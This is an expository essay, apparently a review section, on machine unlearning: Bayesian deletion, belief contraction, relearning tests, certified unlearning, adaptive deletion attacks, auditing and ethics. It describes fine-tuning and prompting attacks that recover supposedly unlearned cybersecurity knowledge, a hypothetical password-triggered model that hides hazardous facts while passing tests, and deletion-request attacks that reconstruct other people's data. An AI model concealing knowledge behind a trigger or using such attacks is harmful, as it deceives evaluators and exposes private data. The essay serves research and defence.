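Information about a quantity can be mixed with other information in the same records. Suppose a learner sees two fair coins land, each showing 0 or 1, and must forget everything about their sum while keeping as much other information as possible. Each toss carries one bit of information, so the two results carry 2 bits. The sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so it carries 1.5 bits. The learner can therefore keep at most half a bit.

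Deleting records cannot achieve this. If the learner deletes the second result and keeps a first result of 1, that remaining result still shows that the sum isn't 0. If it deletes both results, it keeps no information from either.

A fixed rule for summarizing the results also fails. The summary for (0,0) must equal the summary for (1,1), since otherwise it would distinguish a sum of 0 from a sum of 2. The summaries for (0,1) and (1,0) must equal it too, or they would reveal a sum of 1. All four summaries are then the same and carry no information. The learner can do better by choosing some summaries at random:

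| Results | Sum | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | A |
| 1, 0 | 1 | B |
| 0, 0 | 0 | A or B, with equal probability |
| 1, 1 | 2 | A or B, with equal probability |

Each summary has probability 1/2 whatever the sum, so it gives no information about the sum. But a learner who keeps only summary A can rule out (1,0) and raise the probability of (0,1) from 1/4 to 1/2. This reduces the learner's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5, so the learner has kept the maximum of half a bit.

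The best summary is not always unique. If the learner had to give up only whether the sum was odd or even, it could keep either coin's result and delete the other. And sometimes the learner cannot reach the limit at all. Suppose it has seen only the first coin, which gives half a bit about the sum and seems to leave half a bit to keep. For any summary of that result,

P(sum = 0 | summary) = ½ × P(first coin = 0 | summary)

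The left side must stay at 1/4, so the first coin must stay at 1/2, and the learner must discard everything it saw. Training data about ordinary chemistry are more like this case, because they bear on dangerous questions without settling them. Removing all information about those questions could therefore remove much more harmless knowledge than the two-coin example suggests. To calculate that loss, a developer would also need a joint probability distribution over the harmless and dangerous facts, which nobody has for a language model.

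### Belief contraction

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a logical theory of how to remove a belief. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. To contract the set by a sentence, the agent must give up enough beliefs that the remaining ones no longer imply it. If someone believes that Anna is in Paris and that Paris is in France, they cannot give up the belief that Anna is in France without also giving up one of the other two. Logic doesn't determine which one, so the theory adds a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief.

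One of the theory's postulates, recovery, requires that adding the sentence back restore all the old beliefs. Titelbaum's rule for lost certainties and the inverse consistency condition of Montcho and colleagues are similar requirements. But contraction must also satisfy success, meaning that the learner no longer believes the sentence, and Bayesian deletion need not. In the coin example, deleting five heads lowers the probability that the coin favours heads from 0.96 to 0.77. A learner told to stop believing that the coin favours heads would have to lower the probability further, against the evidence of the other 15 tosses.

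Hase's *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets* treats unlearning as a special case of rational belief revision in which a model gives up a belief without adopting a new one. The logical theory assumes an agent that sees every consequence of its beliefs, which language models do not do. Developers also have to decide which consequences should change, such as whether a model that unlearns who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020 should still know how many men have held the office or who was the deputy that year. Hase considers some of these ripple effects desirable but their extent highly subjective, so a forget set and a retain set are not enough to specify the task. "Less confident" is also ambiguous for a language model, because 95% confidence could mean that it answers "yes" 95% of the time or that it always says it is 95% sure.

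Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that models can often infer an unlearned fact from related facts they retain. Their method finds those supporting facts and unlearns a selection of them too, which made the unlearning substantially deeper and preserved the models' general usefulness. The method is close to contraction and has the same drawback, because the model also loses some facts that nobody asked to have removed.

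### Recovering facts from a model's weights

A model may also stop stating a fact but keep it in its weights. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* summarizes a test for this that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed in 2024. The tester splits a set of unrelated facts into two groups, T and V, and applies an unlearning method to both. The tester then fine-tunes the model on T and asks about V. Since learning the facts in T doesn't help the model infer those in V, correct answers about V must come from information that was still in the weights. None of the methods Deeb and Roger tested came close to halving the accuracy on V after this fine-tuning.

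An exact Bayesian learner would pass, because after it deletes T and V and then relearns T, its posterior is conditioned only on the retain set and T. In the coin example, deleting five heads leaves the learner with Beta(10,7), and relearning two of them gives Beta(12,7), with the other three still deleted.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the test to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with 80% of the facts in T and 20% in V. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25%.

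| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on T |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | not applicable |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

RMU and MLP Breaking both disrupt the model's internal activations on the forget set, and fine-tuning restores almost all the lost accuracy. Xiao and colleagues explain that such methods mostly change the few directions in which activations vary most. Many texts share these directions, so fine-tuning on T often reverses more than 90% of the change along them. CIR removes these directions from the gradient, and MCU, the new method, removes them from the loss. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and adding MCU to RMU without CIR barely helps (53.9%). The best combination scores 64.7% on a broad test of general knowledge, compared with 65.1%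 for the original model.

That is considerable progress since *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which found that existing methods tended to either leave knowledge recoverable or damage the model. In that study, emphasizing keywords in the prompt brought back much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, also reported a method that strongly resists relearning. They scored each method by its worst result over many paraphrases and input formats, and many earlier methods did worse than their original evaluations had suggested.

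A score near 25% is the right target for removing hazardous knowledge, but it may be too low for deleting data, because a retrained model might know some of the answers from other sources. The cybersecurity test has no retrained model for comparison, but *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares its unlearned model with a retrained one on TOFU's fictional authors. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forget set again, their unlearned model recovered the answers more slowly than models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO, but resisted relearning less than the retrained model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data, with none of the target examples, can also bring back forgotten content.

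Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. A comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a hypothetical model that outputs the hazardous facts only after a secret password. If that model also resisted fine-tuning, it would pass the test with the facts still in its weights.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning replaces tests with a proof about the unlearning procedure. In the usual version, every set A of possible models must satisfy

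Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), D_f) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Train(D_r) ∈ A] + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean that an observer can hardly tell unlearning from retraining. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, someone who initially thought the two equally likely could never become more than 52.5% sure of either after seeing the model.

Training with differential privacy can provide this guarantee in advance. Such a model depends very little on any one record, so a developer can delete one record without changing the model, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* points out. The standard bound grows to kε for k records. This approach is a reasonable way to honour one person's request, but it does not remove a subject that many records support.

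### Requests that depend on the released model

Many certificates assume that people choose what to delete without reacting to the model. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, describe a user, Alice, who checks a new chatbot and sees no reason to request a deletion. Other people's deletions then change the model, it starts to repeat her personal data, and she asks for that data to be removed. Requests like hers, made in response to the model, are called adaptive.

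*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows how adaptive deletion requests, which depend on the system's earlier outputs, break the guarantee of SISA, the scheme that trains a separate model on each shard of the data. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of every example, and the developer assigns each copy at random to one of three shards. Each shard's model memorizes its own examples and gives a dummy answer to all others, and the system takes a majority vote. It answers correctly when the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. If people then delete exactly the examples that the system gets right, every remaining pair shares a shard, so two of the three models give the dummy answer and accuracy falls to zero. Full retraining would reassign the remaining copies to shards at random and bring accuracy back to about two-thirds.

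The requests revealed the random assignment, and SISA kept using it. Gupta and colleagues prove that a developer can restore the guarantee by adding enough noise to the published predictions to hide the random choices. Their theorem requires too much noise for most realistic uses, although much less was enough to defeat their own attacks on image classifiers. Deterministic methods and methods that draw their random numbers after the request don't have this problem. An exact posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so adaptive requests cannot make Bayesian deletion differ from starting again with the retain set.

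Recent work still often excludes adaptive requests. For example, *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) assumes that requests are independent of the released models.

Even exact retraining does not solve a second problem. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) gives an example with a database that holds either −2, −1 and 2 or −2, 1 and 2. The developer publishes the sum. If it is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The first database sums to −1, so only 2 remains after the deletions, while the second sums to 1, so only −2 remains. Someone who knows how people react and sees only the final sum can tell whether the database once held −1 or 1, even though the developer has deleted that number in both cases.

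The leave-data-out posterior has the same weakness, because it ignores the information in the deletion requests but an outsider can use it. Chourasia and Shah conclude that protecting deleted records requires protecting the remaining ones too, for which they use differential privacy. They also warn against methods that store partial computations, since these can leak deleted data over later releases. A developer who stores each item's contribution to an approximate posterior therefore has to delete the stored contribution as well.

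### How retraining can expose other people's data

Deletion can also harm people who didn't request it. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example. Suppose a developer publishes the median of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9, which is 5. The owner of the 9 then withdraws it, leaving four values. If the developer takes the lower of the two middle values as the new median, publishing it reveals another person's number, 3.

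The exact median is not private even before the deletion, so Cohen and colleagues construct a task that a developer can perform privately once. The dataset contains n/2 secret items, drawn from n possible ones, and some marker records. A fixed list contains n counting questions about the secret items, chosen so that approximate answers to all of them reveal almost every item. The developer has to answer only one batch of these questions, which the number of markers determines. Because the batch is small, the developer can add enough noise to protect everyone and still give useful answers.

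An attacker who owns the markers deletes some of them, which forces the developer to answer the next batch of questions. By repeating this for every batch, the attacker gets answers to the whole list and can reconstruct almost all the secret items. The attack works against any method that stays accurate on the remaining data after each deletion, including perfect retraining. The attacker needs more markers as the dataset grows, but their number can grow arbitrarily slowly.

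That result relies on a weak form of differential privacy, in which δ must shrink to zero but can do so very slowly. The attacker must control a number of records that grows faster than log(1/δ)/ε². With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−12, this expression is about 2,800, which is small compared with a dataset of millions of records. The task is also artificial. A more natural example is a program that divides points on a line into two clusters and publishes their centres. Deleting a point can move a single other point to the other cluster, and the change in the centres then reveals the point that moved. In simulations, this happened several times over a series of deletions.

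Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard. They call a method undeleted-safe if someone who knows only the first release and the deleted records could simulate all the later releases. Exact Bayesian deletion meets this standard if the developer publishes the whole posterior, the data are conditionally independent given θ, and the forget set's likelihood is never zero. The division rule then gives the new posterior from the old one and the deleted records, so publishing the new posterior reveals nothing more about the people whose records remain.

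The guarantee fails without the last condition. In the earlier example of a coin that is either fair or two-headed, five heads and a tail make the learner certain that the coin is fair. The person who contributed the tail learns nothing about the other five tosses from this certainty. If that person withdraws the tail, the correct probability of a two-headed coin becomes 32/33, which reveals that the other five tosses were all heads. The guarantee also fails if the developer publishes only a summary of the posterior, such as its most probable value, or uses the data to choose the prior.

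The standard does not limit what the first release reveals. For instance, anyone who knows the prior can work out from Beta(15,7) that there were 14 heads and 6 tails. To protect the contributors, the developer can add noise to these counts once and then subtract the exact value of each deleted toss. Cohen and colleagues recommend this approach for any method that depends on the data through a small number of sums. The error does not grow with the number of deletions, because the approach is not designed to protect the deleted records. Someone who sees the posterior change from Beta(15,7) to Beta(10,7) can tell that five heads were deleted.

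### What an outsider can check

Comparing predictions before and after a deletion is also the easiest way to verify it. If one person withdraws a head from Beta(15,7), the predicted probability of heads should fall from 0.682 to 0.667. The person can check this, but anyone else who sees both numbers can also work out what the person deleted. For a large neural network, the effect of one record is usually too small to distinguish from the randomness of training.

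No one can confirm a certificate of unlearning by examining a single model. The guarantee concerns the probabilities of all the models that could result, and many procedures could have produced the one the developer releases. An auditor with the code, the retained data and the prior could recompute the posterior for a simple model. For a neural network, this would require the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid, and would give the auditor access to everyone else's data.

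Outsiders therefore rely on indirect tests, which must match the aim. A membership inference attack can look for traces of particular records, but a model that passes may still retain knowledge of the whole subject. Yoon and colleagues add that a model's failure to answer is no evidence of deletion, because a model that still has the information may refuse to give it. They point out that several papers use TOFU without its retrained model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as success. Inspecting the model's internals helps, but *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), which proposes such an audit, warns against treating the results as deletion certificates or training models to improve them.

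### An ethical objection and the Bayesian replies

*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) argues that researchers have not made clear which kind of forgetting they offer or whether people are owed that kind. It distinguishes never having known something (or forgetting it exactly), forgetting it imperfectly, and knowing it but not acting on it. In one example, anonymous posts falsely accuse a man named Dorian of fraud, a language model repeats the accusation, and he wants it removed completely. An approximate method may leave traces that someone can find with a clever prompt, and an output filter leaves the accusation in the model.

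They also appeal to the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they can do. A friend cannot erase every trace of an embarrassing evening from memory, but a developer can retrain a model without the data, so it may be fair to demand more of the developer. For version 2.0 of its image generator Stable Diffusion, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, but it kept the work of artists who had objected to its use. Aslam and colleagues want developers to state which kind of forgetting they provide and to justify any choice weaker than the first.

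A Bayesian can answer the complaint about clarity, because the leave-data-out posterior defines the result of learning without the posts about Dorian, and the KL divergence measures how far an approximation is from that result. But nobody can compute either for a language model, so Dorian would know what he is owed without any assurance that he has received it. The definition also covers only the posts in the forget set. If another document repeats the accusation, the model may still assign it a high probability.

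Bayesians can also draw a practical recommendation from the principle about ability. A developer who expects deletion requests can choose a model that allows exact deletion, such as a linear layer on a network trained without user data. The developer is not obliged to choose such a model just because they can, since it may be less useful to everyone else, but a developer who decides against it has to defend that decision on those grounds.

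The Bayesian argument is less able to answer the objection that a system still knows the deleted data even if it never acts on it. A learner who remembers the deleted records but bases every decision on the leave-data-out posterior makes the same decisions as one who has lost them. A system like EASE, which corrects a language model's predictions without changing its weights, would also make the same decisions if its correction were perfect. Aslam and colleagues compare this to a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to use the files. The citizens can reasonably object to the files, however reliable the promise. Bayesian decision theory can assign a loss to possessing the files, but it doesn't determine how large that loss is.
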